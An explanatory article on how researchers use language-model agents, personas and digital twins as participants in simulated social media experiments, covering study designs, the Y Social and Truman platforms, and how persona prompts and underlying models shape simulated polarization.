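# Using AI agents and digital twins as participants in simulated social media experiments

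## What it means to enrol AI agents in a social media experiment

A simulated social media experiment runs on a closed copy of a social network instead of on Facebook, X or Reddit. Researchers control the whole copy, including its feed, profiles and buttons for posting and liking. In recent years they have begun to fill these copies with agents, which are accounts whose posts, comments or reactions come from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

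*Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in autumn 2024 in which American adults downloaded an app called Spark Social and spent fifteen minutes reading and writing about energy and climate. The feed looked like any other, but each participant shared it with six AI agents and no other humans.

### Why researchers build their own feeds

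Part of the reason is that the large platforms have closed their data. X and Reddit now charge tens of thousands of dollars for full research access, according to Neubrander and colleagues. Cheaper data would help, but experiments also require changing the platform. To test whether people argue less when the box at the top of the feed reads "What are you curious about?" instead of "What's on your mind?", a researcher needs the box changed for a random half of the users, and on a commercial platform only the company can do that. Companies occasionally cooperate, as Meta did with outside academics on experiments with real Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, describe such partnerships as rare and highly selective, and even then the platform's own staff make every change.

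Experiments on live platforms can also involve people who never agreed to take part. A researcher who studies reactions to harassment there must wait for it to happen or stage it in front of strangers. In *VIRENA*, which describes their own research platform, Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi (2026) point out that informed consent is hard to obtain on real platforms, and that experiments there can expose participants to harmful content or alter their digital footprints. In a closed feed, researchers can ask for consent first, and the victim of the harassment can be fictional.

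Condom-Tibau and colleagues compared six established ways of experimenting on social media and found that surveys, mock platforms and computer simulations do best on control and reproducibility and worst on resemblance to real platforms. The ratings are their own judgements on a three-point scale, but the trade-off between control and realism is hard to dispute, because researchers gain control by removing most of what makes a real platform complicated. Some researchers accept less control to stay closer to real life, either by asking volunteers to install browser extensions that rearrange a real feed or by building custom feeds on open networks such as Bluesky. Neither method lets them decide what the other people in a conversation write.

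### From scripted actors to agents

Researchers could already control what participants saw on a simulated site before language models were good enough to help. In 2018 Dominic DiFranzo and Natalie Bazarova of Cornell University introduced the Truman Platform, named after *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that everyone around him is an actor. According to Cornell Social Media Lab's *The Truman Platform*, researchers write every simulated user, post, like and notification themselves, and each participant enters a private copy of the site believing that the other users are real. Events are timed relative to the moment the participant joins. In the examples from Cornell Social Media Lab's *Defining your Simulation*, a post can carry a time stamp of 12 hours and 30 minutes before that moment, and a comment can arrive 62 hours and 31 minutes after it. Two people who sign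 up a week apart therefore see the same events at the same intervals, except for whatever the experiment varies on purpose.

In the Cornell team's 2018 study of cyberbullying, nearly 300 people used EatSnap.Love, an imitation Instagram for food, and came across four bullying messages, including "Your life is sad, look at what you eat." Some participants could see the size of their audience and were notified that others knew when they had read a post. According to a university release carried by Newswise, these participants were more likely to intervene because they felt accountable.

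A scripted actor cannot hold a conversation. Cornell Social Media Lab's *Best practices for simulation building* advises making any reply to a participant's post generic enough to suit any photo. That works for a comment like "looks delicious" but fails as soon as the participant asks a question.

In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) ran an agent-only simulation, in which a language model did the writing and no humans took part. They wanted to know how the rule that ranks a news feed changes the conversation among everyone who reads it. An experiment that alters individual users' feeds cannot show this well, because the effect arises from interactions between users.

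They took 500 Twitter users from the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of political attitudes, and wrote a character description for each from the survey answers. The model, GPT-3.5, added a name, hobbies and personality traits. Agents chosen to post received 15 news stories from 1 July 2020 and shared one with a comment. Other agents then took turns reading a feed, liking posts and commenting, and each reaction could change what the next agent saw. The researchers ran this under three ranking rules. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, an automated classifier, and measured contact between Democrats and Republicans with an index:

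(cross-party interactions − same-party interactions) ÷ (all such interactions)

The index runs from −1, when agents interact only with their own side, to 1, when they interact only with the other.

| Feed | Ranking rule | Toxicity | Index, comments | Index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts only | Most likes and comments | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| All accounts | Most likes and comments | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
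| All accounts, "bridging" | Most likes from the party opposed to the author's | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

The bridging feed did best on both cross-party contact and toxicity. Some of the extra contact follows from the design, since a feed that promotes posts liked by the other party will keep showing them to that party. The low toxicity is more surprising, but it rests on a classifier's scores over roughly one simulated day, with no panel of human readers, and Törnberg and colleagues warn that training makes language models politer than real users. They offered the result as a range of possible outcomes to guide later research, which seems about right for a 2023 model with few agents.

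Later work brought people back in mixed experiments, where human participants and agents share one simulated platform. Spark Social was one. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, made another by rebuilding Truman with agents as bullies, victims and bystanders, so that 34 young adults could practise speaking up. In one of their scenarios, a student posts an embarrassing photo of a friend without realising the harm. The agent playing the student deletes the photo only if the participant both explains what is wrong with posting it and acknowledges that the student meant no harm. If the participant accuses the student of bullying, the agent posts a second photo. If the student's replies had been scripted, the scriptwriter would have had to foresee every wording of the explanation. Cornell DesignAI Group's *Truman Agents* describes casts that combine scripted characters with others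 run by a language model, and several people can log on to the same feed.

Around the same time, researchers began to build digital twins, which are agents based on data about one real person and meant to answer or act as that person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave the interviews to a language model. The resulting agents reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

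### How one agent produces an action

A language model does not by itself remember earlier calls, so at every turn the software has to resend, as text, everything an agent is supposed to know about itself and its surroundings. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) prints the prompts for its simulated platform, which resembles X. One agent's turn goes roughly like this.

The text opens with the persona prompt, which describes the individual agent. In Y Social, it specifies the agent's age, political leaning, interests, level of education and five personality traits. Each trait is either high or low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible personalities. Next comes the default template, which contains the instructions, action list and settings that all agents in a system share unless the researcher changes them. Y Social's template forbids the model to refuse, requires it to stay in character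 without describing its profile, and limits every text to 200 characters. The available actions include posting, commenting, sharing news and following another account.

The software then gives the model posts selected by a ranking rule, for example the most recent or the most popular. If the agent is about to comment, the model also receives a limited number of earlier messages from the thread. Some other systems store a memory of the agent's past experience, which the software can search before each decision.

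The model returns text, and the software turns it into an action. When the agent reads a post, the model is prompted to return YES, NO or NEUTRAL, and the program records a like, a dislike or nothing. When the agent comments, the program stores the returned text as the comment, along with its hashtags and mentions. The ranking rules can then place the comment in other agents' feeds, where it becomes part of their input. This last step turns separate model calls into a simulated network. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) applies the same cycle, giving each agent a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 steps and letting it like, comment, repost or follow.

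An agent's persona determines less of its behaviour than the word "agent" suggests. When a Y Social agent picks a new account to follow from a list of suggestions, ordinary code makes a weighted random choice without using the model. For the agent's next action, the prompt tells the model to select a word "randomly" from the action list. A shy agent therefore has no instruction to post less often than a talkative one, whatever its persona prompt contains.

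### Three jobs for an agent

Researchers enrol AI agents in experiments for very different purposes. *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (Henning and Camerer, 2026) distinguishes agents that serve as controlled partners for human participants from agents that replace the participants. Digital twins need a separate category because they have to meet a stricter test.

An agent in the first role is a confederate, the psychology term for someone who poses as a fellow participant but follows the researcher's instructions. The six accounts on Spark Social were confederates, and so is the student with the photo. Their posts are part of the treatment, and the data come from the human participants. A confederate therefore doesn't have to be typical, but it does have to be believable and consistent. *SimSpark* (2025) shows how agents fail at this. Participants had trouble telling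 agents from real users in the full version, but found it easier once the researchers had removed parts of the design. One agent posted a heartfelt prayer after a shooting and followed it with "Happy coding everyone!" Others, which lacked settings for social media habits, sometimes posted more than ten times a day. Confederates also need to be consistent from one participant to the next, and language model agents are less so than Truman was, because two people who meet the same bully agent will read different words from it.

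A stand-in is an agent whose responses count as data in place of a human participant's. Törnberg's 500 agents were stand-ins. Believability is not enough, because the group has to match a population in both its average and its variation. Agents' answers often vary less than people's do, which is called under-dispersion. A group can also fail to match people even when each agent behaves sensibly. Henning and Camerer describe an experimental market in which human traders often push the price of an asset to about three times its underlying value before it crashes. Agents running on six different language models, given the same instructions, were poor stand-ins because they traded better than people and mostly kept the price near the underlying value.

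Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. Henning and Camerer treat them as problems to be fixed, and cite a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's responses correlated with the human results at 0.91. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that researchers who simulate social media often assume their agents reproduce the attitudes and group differences of real populations, which nobody has yet validated convincingly. The two positions are compatible, since agents that do well in survey experiments may not do well in a feed where they react to one another for many rounds. In *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, 31 researchers suggest using agents to screen designs cheaply and then testing the promising ones on people, an approach that can work even if the agents are fairly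 inaccurate.

A digital twin must match one individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin's task as answering new questions as that person would, and adds that every twin is a lossy representation because no set of data captures a whole person. A group of twins can match a population's average without matching the individuals in it. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a policy and 40 oppose it, and their 100 twins are randomly assigned answers in the same 60 to 40 split. The averages will be identical, but only about 52 twins will agree with their own originals (36 supporters and 16 opponents), when coin tosses would produce about 50 matches. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) makes the general point that a twin can pass at one level and fail at another.

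An agent can be based on one real person's data without serving as that person's digital twin. Each of Törnberg's personas began with one real survey respondent, but the model then generated a name and hobbies for it, and the researchers drew conclusions only about the group. They would have needed digital twins to predict what a particular respondent would post.

### Two meanings of "digital twin"

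The term "digital twin" comes from engineering and manufacturing, where it means a computer model of a real system that people can experiment on without touching the original, according to *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026). In social media research, the original may be a person, as in Park's interviews, or a platform.

Y Social is a twin of a platform. The 2024 preprint calls it a "social media digital twin", and *YSocial*, the later journal version (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2026), calls it a "virtual twin", but "platform twin" is clearer than either. The software reproduces the actions a user can take, the rules that rank posts and suggest accounts, and a database of everything that happens. It is a loose copy by engineering standards, since it borrows common features of X, Mastodon and Bluesky and does not track any one of them. Its accounts are invented characters. Platform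 twins and twins of people can therefore be used separately: a simulated platform can run for a simulated year without a twin of any person, and a person's twin can fill in a questionnaire without a platform.

Some authors stretch the term "digital twin" further. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) applies it to whole populations built from synthetic personas with the right mix of demographic traits. These agents are stand-ins rather than twins because they aren't modelled on particular people.

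## Choosing who is human, who is artificial, and what the agents are for

Simulated social media experiments can use only agents or mix them with human participants. In a mixed experiment, either each participant gets a private copy of the platform and meets only agents there, or several participants share a copy with one another and the agents. The choice among these three designs largely determines how many people a study needs and which questions it can answer, so researchers have to make it before they write any persona prompts.

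### One person among agents

Participants in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) first answered questions about several topics. The researchers then put each participant into a Reddit-like conversation that leaned against their most extreme view. When the participant commented, ChatGPT replied as one of several personas, picked at random. One persona, BlueSkyRider, was a 45-year-old white woman who had lived in California all her life.

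With human opponents, the researchers would have had to find someone with the opposite view for every participant, get both online at the same time and keep them there. Agents are always available and can argue against whatever view a participant holds.

The design also simplifies the statistics. Participants can't influence one another, so each counts as a separate observation. Neubrander and colleagues gave each of 2,282 adults a separate feed on Spark Social, so a participant who started an argument disrupted only their own feed.

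The drawback of this design is that everything a participant sees from others comes from a language model. Researchers can observe how a person writes for an apparent audience, but not how a human audience would respond. For example, if a new prompt at the top of the feed leads participants to ask better questions, researchers can't tell whether other people would give better answers or whether the habit would spread. Agents that run on the same model may also share phrasing and temperament, so six of them may differ less from one another than six people would.

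### Several people and agents together

When several people share a feed, researchers can observe how they affect one another. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, divided 221 undergraduates among nine discussion threads. Three threads had only human members, three included generic agents and three included agents with personas. Participants spent six minutes in their thread and could return for further sessions over four days.

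In the human-only threads, 63% of the people who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in threads with generic agents and 21% in threads with persona agents. Most of that drop came from the agents' own replies, which reached about two thirds of the participants. Replies between humans are more informative. Participants wrote an average of 0.48 replies to other humans when no agents were present, 0.50 alongside persona agents, and only 0.35 alongside generic agents. The generic agents asked more questions, and people answered them, so the agents may have drawn some replies that would otherwise have gone to other humans. Detecting such a shift requires more than one person per feed.

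The human posts were also more varied when agents were present. Chakraborty and colleagues turned each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity of every pair of human posts in a thread. Similarity was 0.40 in the human-only threads and 0.30 to 0.31 in the threads with agents. People in the human-only threads tended to stay on common themes such as Friendsgiving and football.

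That last result is based on only three threads per condition. If the first few people in a thread happen to write about football, the people after them are likely to do the same, so their posts are not independent evidence of how broad conversations are. For a question about whole conversations, the 73 students in the human-only threads are closer to three observations than to 73.

Every group design has this problem, so group designs need many participants. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used a road-choice game instead of a social feed, but the arithmetic is the same. Each room had 20 seats, of which 5, 10 or 15 belonged to agents, and 240 people yielded 24 rooms, or eight of each kind. Rooms with fewer agents needed more humans, and the researchers filled those larger quotas first, so the mix in a room was confounded with how early its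 players had arrived. The researchers limit their causal conclusions for that reason. Six people also dropped out permanently, and a dropout in a shared room changes the game for everyone who stays instead of just removing one observation, as it would in a one-person design.

Researchers who want to know how the share of agents affects a group need to test more than two shares. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in groups whose members repeatedly described things to one another, and found that the groups did not change steadily as the share rose. Comparing all-human groups with groups that are half agents therefore gives little basis for predicting what happens when a quarter of the members are agents. Each additional share requires its own set of groups, and so more human participants.

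### Agents only

An agent-only simulation needs no human participants, so researchers can run it as often as their budget for model calls allows. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) ran the same procedure with people, with agents and with an equal mix of both, so their results show unusually clearly how useful repetition is.

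Their network was a grid of 25 positions, each holding a statement about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. A participant read the statements around one position, chose the one the group would most likely accept, and rewrote it. The new version replaced the old one, and a different participant took the next turn. Eight rounds made 200 turns, so the human-only network needed 200 people and the mixed one 100. The researchers ran each of these networks once and the agent-only network 21 times.

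A language model coded every statement as 1 (yes, red meat does), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or both). The researchers then measured polarization as the variance of these codes:

P = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

N is the number of positions, zᵢ is the code of the statement at position i, and z̄ is the average code. P is 0 when all the statements take the same side and 1 when they split evenly between yes and no. At the end, P was 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the mixed network, and it averaged 0.36 in the agent-only runs.

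Polarization was 0.25 lower in the mixed network than in the human one, but this may not mean that mixing people with agents reduces polarization, because each type was run only once. Gaubert and colleagues ran another 21 agent-only networks in which agents gave their own opinion instead of the group's likely view. Average polarization rose to 0.57, and the published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If human and mixed networks vary by a similar amount, the 0.25 gap could easily be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary and ask for more runs.

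Researchers can also use agents to test whole platforms that do not exist. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) use them to ask whether a different platform design could reduce the core dysfunctions of social media. Older simulations could also explore such alternatives, but their simulated users followed simple decision rules and could not argue about politics in words.

Leaving people out of a simulation can make its results misleading, as work by Chakraborty and colleagues shows. Before the student experiment, they had agents continue 120 real Reddit discussions. The agents' comments resembled one another far more than the human ones did, with an average similarity of 0.541 for generic agents and 0.458 for persona agents, against 0.225 for people. In the student threads, the people's own posts seem to have become more varied, whereas someone who saw only the simulation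 might reasonably have predicted that adding agents to a thread would make it less varied. The simulation gave a fair picture of how agents write, but it contained no people who could react to them. Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing a simulated effect with one measured in people, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* does with a field experiment.

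### Agents as background or as the treatment

Researchers can use agents to fill the feed while varying something else, or they can vary the agents' behaviour. Two studies by overlapping teams at Duke University show the difference.

Van Loon, Katta and colleagues (2025) used agents as background in *Designing Social Media to Promote Productive Political Dialogue*. To learn whether a platform could encourage open-minded political conversation, they varied its status affordances, the features that let users gain or display standing. The sample was 1,043 Americans, according to the July 2026 version of the preprint. Because the study compares versions of the platform, the agents should behave alike in all of them.

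Background agents can be somewhat unrealistic without ruining the comparison between conditions, because participants in every condition encounter the same flaws. This holds only if the flaws are unrelated to the feature being tested. For example, if a platform rewards courtesy but every agent on it is already courteous, the reward has little room to improve behavior, and the experiment will understate how much it could help on a less courteous site.

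In *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions*, Allamong, Bail and colleagues (2025) made the agents' behaviour the treatment. Participants used a mobile app whose feed varied in political incivility, with GPT-4 agents driving the discussions. People who got the uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, but they wrote more original posts, and their writing contained more profanity and insults. Their opinion of the other party's voters also worsened, while their opinion of their own side stayed the same.

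Researchers could hardly establish this by watching a real platform, where hostile people may seek out hostile threads. Random assignment rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show exactly what the agents did to produce the effect, since a model told to be uncivil may also write shorter posts, sound more certain or give fewer reasons. Researchers who use agents this way should measure features like these in the feeds, as well as incivility. The rise in original posts is harder to interpret. People who disliked arguing with the agents may have preferred to address the whole feed, but the pattern alone isn't enough to confirm that.

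In some experiments, the treatment is the presence of AI. Chakraborty and colleagues compared threads with and without agents. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that added AI-written summaries to simulated feeds. Participants' comments improved in quality, but engagement fell. Agents in experiments like these don't necessarily have to pass as human. Allamong and colleagues used GPT-4 to play rude people, so an insult that sounded machine-made would have weakened their experiment. But if the question is how AI affects a conversation, an agent that sounds more polite than a person may be an accurate example of the AI being studied.

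Researchers who vary the presence of agents must also decide whether to add agents or substitute them for people. Chakraborty and colleagues added agents, which contributed 74 to 79 comments in each agent condition on top of the roughly 150 to 160 that students wrote. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having more participants, whether human or artificial. The road-choice experiment kept every room at 20 players and replaced people with agents, and Gaubert and colleagues likewise kept 25 positions. Substitution holds group size constant but also removes people, so a change in the group's behaviour may come from the missing humans as much as from the agents. Including an all-human group of each size would help separate these effects, if resources allow.

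### Frozen or live content

Frozen content is written before the participant arrives and does not change in response to the participant's actions. A person may have written it, as on the original Truman Platform, or a model may have. Agents write live content during the session and can respond to the participant.

Freezing the text lets researchers read all of it before participants do. They can remove a threat or a false medical claim, match the two conditions for length and topic, and let another team rerun the study with identical text. But an experiment on how people handle an argument needs agents that argue back, which is why the study of intellectual humility on a Reddit-like platform used replies generated live.

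Freezing content gives researchers more control over what each participant sees, but it can make the comparison between conditions less trustworthy. Suppose a researcher generates one civil feed and one uncivil feed, freezes both, and shows each to 500 people. If the uncivil feed happens to contain a memorable story about a hospital bill, any difference between the groups might come from the incivility or from the story. Recruiting another 5,000 people would not help, because everyone shown the uncivil feed would read the same story. Live generation gives each participant a fresh sample of text, so such accidents tend to average out. A researcher who wants frozen content would do better to generate perhaps ten feeds per condition, freeze them all, and randomly assign participants among them.

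Researchers can also combine the two methods. On Spark Social, every feed opened with the same posts, a few more fixed posts arrived in the first five minutes, and the agents wrote the rest live. This gave all participants the same start, but the fixed posts soon became a small part of what they could read because the agents produced about 55 posts and comments per participant. Another combination is to let agents talk to one another live, then freeze the conversation before any human sees it.

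### Thirty agents and one reader

Donkers and Ziegler (2025) chose that last combination in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* to study how a polarized conversation affects the person reading it. Their topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone regardless of need.

One experiment used a network of 30 agents, each with an opinion value between −1 and 1, where the two ends represented opposite positions on the issue. A formula set the probability that an agent would react to a message. This gives researchers a direct way to control how busy a network is.

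The agents interacted among themselves for ten rounds, building up a history of messages and reactions. The researchers then froze the feed and let in one human participant, who had ten minutes to use the platform as they normally would. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), a companion paper, first presents the agent-only experiments, then presents the human study as a test of whether real users find such environments meaningful.

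In the human study, the agents' discussion was either moderate or polarized, and the recommendations favoured posts supporting basic income, posts opposing it, or neither. Combining these conditions gave six versions of the platform. Donkers and Ziegler recruited 122 experienced social media users, and each saw one version.

Participants rated the polarized discussion higher than the moderate one on polarization (4.46 vs. 3.35) and emotionality (3.58 vs. 2.44). They also found group identity more prominent in the polarized discussion and saw less uncertainty in what the agents wrote. Their own opinions on basic income did not change significantly.

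Donkers and Ziegler describe the results as empirical support for theories of online polarization, which seems too strong. The agents in the polarized condition had instructions to write emotionally, and participants rated their writing as emotional. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, which confirms that the treatment reached participants as intended. The check was useful because a model told to sound angry can produce text that readers find merely wordy. But theories of polarization mostly concern how such writing affects readers, such as whether they harden their views, turn against the other side or fall silent.

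The study is less informative on those questions. It divided 122 people among six versions, so each version had only about 20. Even pooling all the moderate versions and comparing them with all the polarized ones leaves about 61 people in each group. That is enough to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect only if the groups differ by about half a standard deviation or more. Few people change their opinion of an economic policy that much after ten minutes of reading. The lack of a significant change in opinion is therefore as consistent with a feed that persuades people slightly as with one that persuades nobody.

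Participants also did very little. They left between 0.28 and 0.77 comments each, depending on the condition, and 19% took no action at all. An average of 0.28 means that at least 72% of that group never commented. On Spark Social, where agents could answer, participants wrote more than four comments each in 15 minutes. The two studies differ in topic, app and instructions, so the comparison proves nothing by itself, but people have less reason to comment in a feed where no one will reply. The engagement figures also need caution because they imply about 137 participants instead of the stated 122.

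A follow-up could keep the ten agent-only rounds, which are a good way to produce a feed with a believable history, and let the agents stay active after the participant arrives. Participants would no longer see identical feeds, but the study could measure what people do when someone from the other side answers them.

### From the question to the design

When a question fits more than one row of the table below, the design that needs fewer people per observation is usually the better one to start with, because it is easier to repeat.

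| Research question | Who is on the platform | What the agents are for | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new button or prompt change how people write? | One person among agents | Background, alike in every condition | Shared opening, then live | Neubrander and colleagues |
| How do people respond to insults or other behaviour aimed at them? | One person among agents | Their behaviour is the treatment | Live, with measurements of what the agents wrote | Allamong and colleagues |
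| How do people perceive a certain kind of discussion? | One person among agents | Their behaviour is the treatment | Frozen, in several versions per condition | Donkers and Ziegler, whose feed was frozen |
| Does AI in a group change how its human members treat one another? | Several people and agents, plus all-human groups | Their presence or share is the treatment | Live, with many groups | Chakraborty and colleagues |
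| What might a different ranking rule do to a whole network? | Agents only, then people for the promising rules | Stand-ins | Live, with many runs | Törnberg and colleagues |

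## Writing persona prompts, and what they do to behaviour

A persona prompt can be a sentence or two. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) described each agent by gender, age group, region, type of neighbourhood and schooling, and sometimes added a stance on the topic. Other researchers write thousands of words of life history. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), an analysis of 83 prompts for generating personas, found that researchers ask for demographics, behaviours and attitudes, and often tell the model to be concise.

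Researchers can draw a persona's demographic facts from a census, but published tables often count each attribute separately. Drawing income from one table and insurance from another can produce a persona who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health cover. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by sampling age, sex, race and state from data that count the people with each combination. A census doesn't record opinions, so researchers who need agents with political views often use election surveys.

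Unlike these two sources, real posts show how people write online. *BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025) groups 236,331 users of the social network Bluesky by the content and style of their posts, so an agent can imitate a type of user without being a digital twin of any one person.

The remaining option is to let a language model invent the person. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) asked a model questions from the American Voices Project, a large interview study, and used the model's answers as backstories.

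### One persona at three lengths

Here is a fictional garden-centre manager, first in three facts:

> You are a 52-year-old woman from Ohio.

This leaves her opinions to the model, which will fill them in from whatever it associates with women of that age in Ohio. That may be fine if she only has to comment on holiday photos. A second version adds the kind of information found in a survey:

> You are a 52-year-old woman from Ohio. You finished high school and manage a garden centre. You are slightly conservative and voted Republican in 2024. The cost of living worries you most. You like fishing and baking shows.

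Now the researcher can put her on one side of a debate. A third version adds a history and some habits:

> You took over the garden centre when your father had a stroke, and nearly lost it in 2009. You rarely post about politics, but you reply when someone gets a fact about small businesses wrong. You write short comments without hashtags and drop a subject once you have made your point.

A persona's history gives the agent reasons for its views and something to say if a participant asks. Its habits probably matter more in a feed, because they govern when and how the agent writes. But the researcher has to balance each extra detail across agents. If all the conservative agents have struggling businesses and none of the liberal ones do, participants may be reacting to the hardship instead of the politics.

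### How much polarization the persona supplies

Turning a survey answer into a sentence about a person can change its meaning. A survey records which party someone voted for, but often not how much they care. In a persona prompt, the vote becomes an instruction that the model receives before every action.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, measured how such sentences affect a simulated network. They built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Study, which asks people to rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became a statement that the agent loved the group, and a rating of 10 or less became a statement that the agent hated the group. The full persona also named the agent's party and its 2020 vote. The researchers then removed these three kinds of statement one after another.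 The shortest version still included the agent's demographics, interests, most important issues and general ideology, such as "slightly liberal".

Before the agents interacted, the researchers measured polarization by asking each agent how warmly it felt towards the two parties, which good and bad traits it saw in their members, and whom it would follow. The agents then used a platform resembling Twitter, where they could repost, share news and follow accounts whose posts they had reposted. The main measure was the E-I index, which applies the calculation from Törnberg's 2023 simulation to links between accounts. A value of −1 again means complete separation of the parties. Each simulation had 500 agents and 5,000 steps, and the researchers ran every setting ten times.

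| Persona | Gap in warmth between the parties | Preference for following own party, before contact | Cross-party links in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points wider than in the survey | At its maximum | Virtually none |
| Without love and hate | About the same as in the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party | Narrower than in the survey | Smaller | Near the real rate for Republican agents |
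| Also without past vote | Narrower than in the survey | Smaller still | Near the real rate for Democratic agents |

With the full persona, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. The agents had not yet interacted with each other, so interaction can't explain those answers.

The network results also point to the persona text as a cause of polarization. With the platform unchanged, deleting a few sentences from the personas took the network from near-total separation to close to the 21.5% of cross-party links that an earlier study found among US state legislators on Twitter. Making the same deletions only in the public biographies, which other agents read before deciding whether to follow, had little effect, so the agents separated mainly because of what their own prompts contained. Michailidis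 and colleagues do not calculate how much of the polarization came from the text and how much from interaction, but the persona text accounts for most of the polarization in excess of the legislator benchmark.

The shortest persona isn't necessarily the most accurate. The real cross-party rate of 21.5% corresponds to an E-I index of −0.57, so the network was still quite segregated, and its members knew which party they belonged to. An agent that follows opponents only after its party label is removed reaches a similar rate by a different process. The network's members were also legislators, who aren't typical users. No version of the persona matched every benchmark, and the researchers recommend removing parts of the persona to test how fragile a result is, instead of searching for the correct one.

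They suggest that the model gives political statements too much weight simply because they are in the prompt. To test whether other details would dilute the politics, they told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. Political polarization did not change. Agents divided more over soccer as the political statements were removed, which fits the explanation, but never as much as they had over politics. Party seems to make agents avoid each other more than its share of the prompt would explain.

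The 2023 simulation by Törnberg's team used the same rule for turning ratings into love and hate, so its personas may have caused part of the near-total separation in the feed of followed accounts. Its comparison of the three feeds is more reliable because they all used the same personas.

### The model underneath

Simulations usually run different personas on the same model, but the model can also influence how an agent behaves. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated the two influences by rotating personas among five open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters. Each persona came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and consisted of a display name, a short biography and up to five old posts. Across 214 simulations, agents wrote posts and commented on one another's.

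The researchers trained a classifier to identify the author of a text from its words and letter patterns. It identified the right persona 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance over 43 personas, and the right model 92% of the time, against 20% by chance. The persona result is stronger relative to chance, at 14 times the chance rate compared with about five for the model, so the personas clearly affected the writing.

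A fairer comparison puts the two influences on the same scale. Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona and looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases it was the same model playing someone else. They also measured how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explained:

| Models in the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
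|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The choice of model explained more of the variation than the persona did, slightly more with two models and much more with four. With four models, the persona had no predictive value on data held back from the analysis. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small.

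The four-model figures come from only 24 simulations that all used the same four models, and every reader was an agent, so people might not share the preference for gpt-oss. The personas may also have been unusually alike, since they were based on Moltbook posts written by language models. Whatever the exact percentages, a researcher who mixes models to get more varied agents should rotate the personas among them. If one model plays all the conservatives and another plays all the liberals, any difference between the two sides may come from the models rather than the personas.

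### Caricature and flattening

A persona can also influence an agent too much. In *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), GPT-4 answered questions about computers and electronics. It discussed computers when answering as "a person", but wrote mostly about identity when answering as a nonbinary person.

Cheng and colleagues call a persona's answer a caricature if it meets two conditions. First, a classifier must be able to tell it apart from the answers of an unspecified "person". That alone is harmless, because people with different backgrounds often do give different answers. Second, the answer must exaggerate, which the researchers scored on a scale from 0, where the text is as focused on the topic as the unspecified person's answer, to 1, where it resembles what the model writes when given the persona but no topic. Caricature was worst for political and marginalized groups and for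 general, uncontroversial topics, perhaps because a broad topic gives the model little else to write about.

Adding a user's real posts to the prompt does not necessarily help. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models reply to political posts as 1,186 users of X. The prompt first gave only the user's political leaning, then added examples of the user's own posts. With the examples, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their side 95% of the time, up from 45%. But for neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The replies also became more toxic. Researchers who want a moderate agent should check that it stays moderate, since a few political posts in its prompt may make it partisan.

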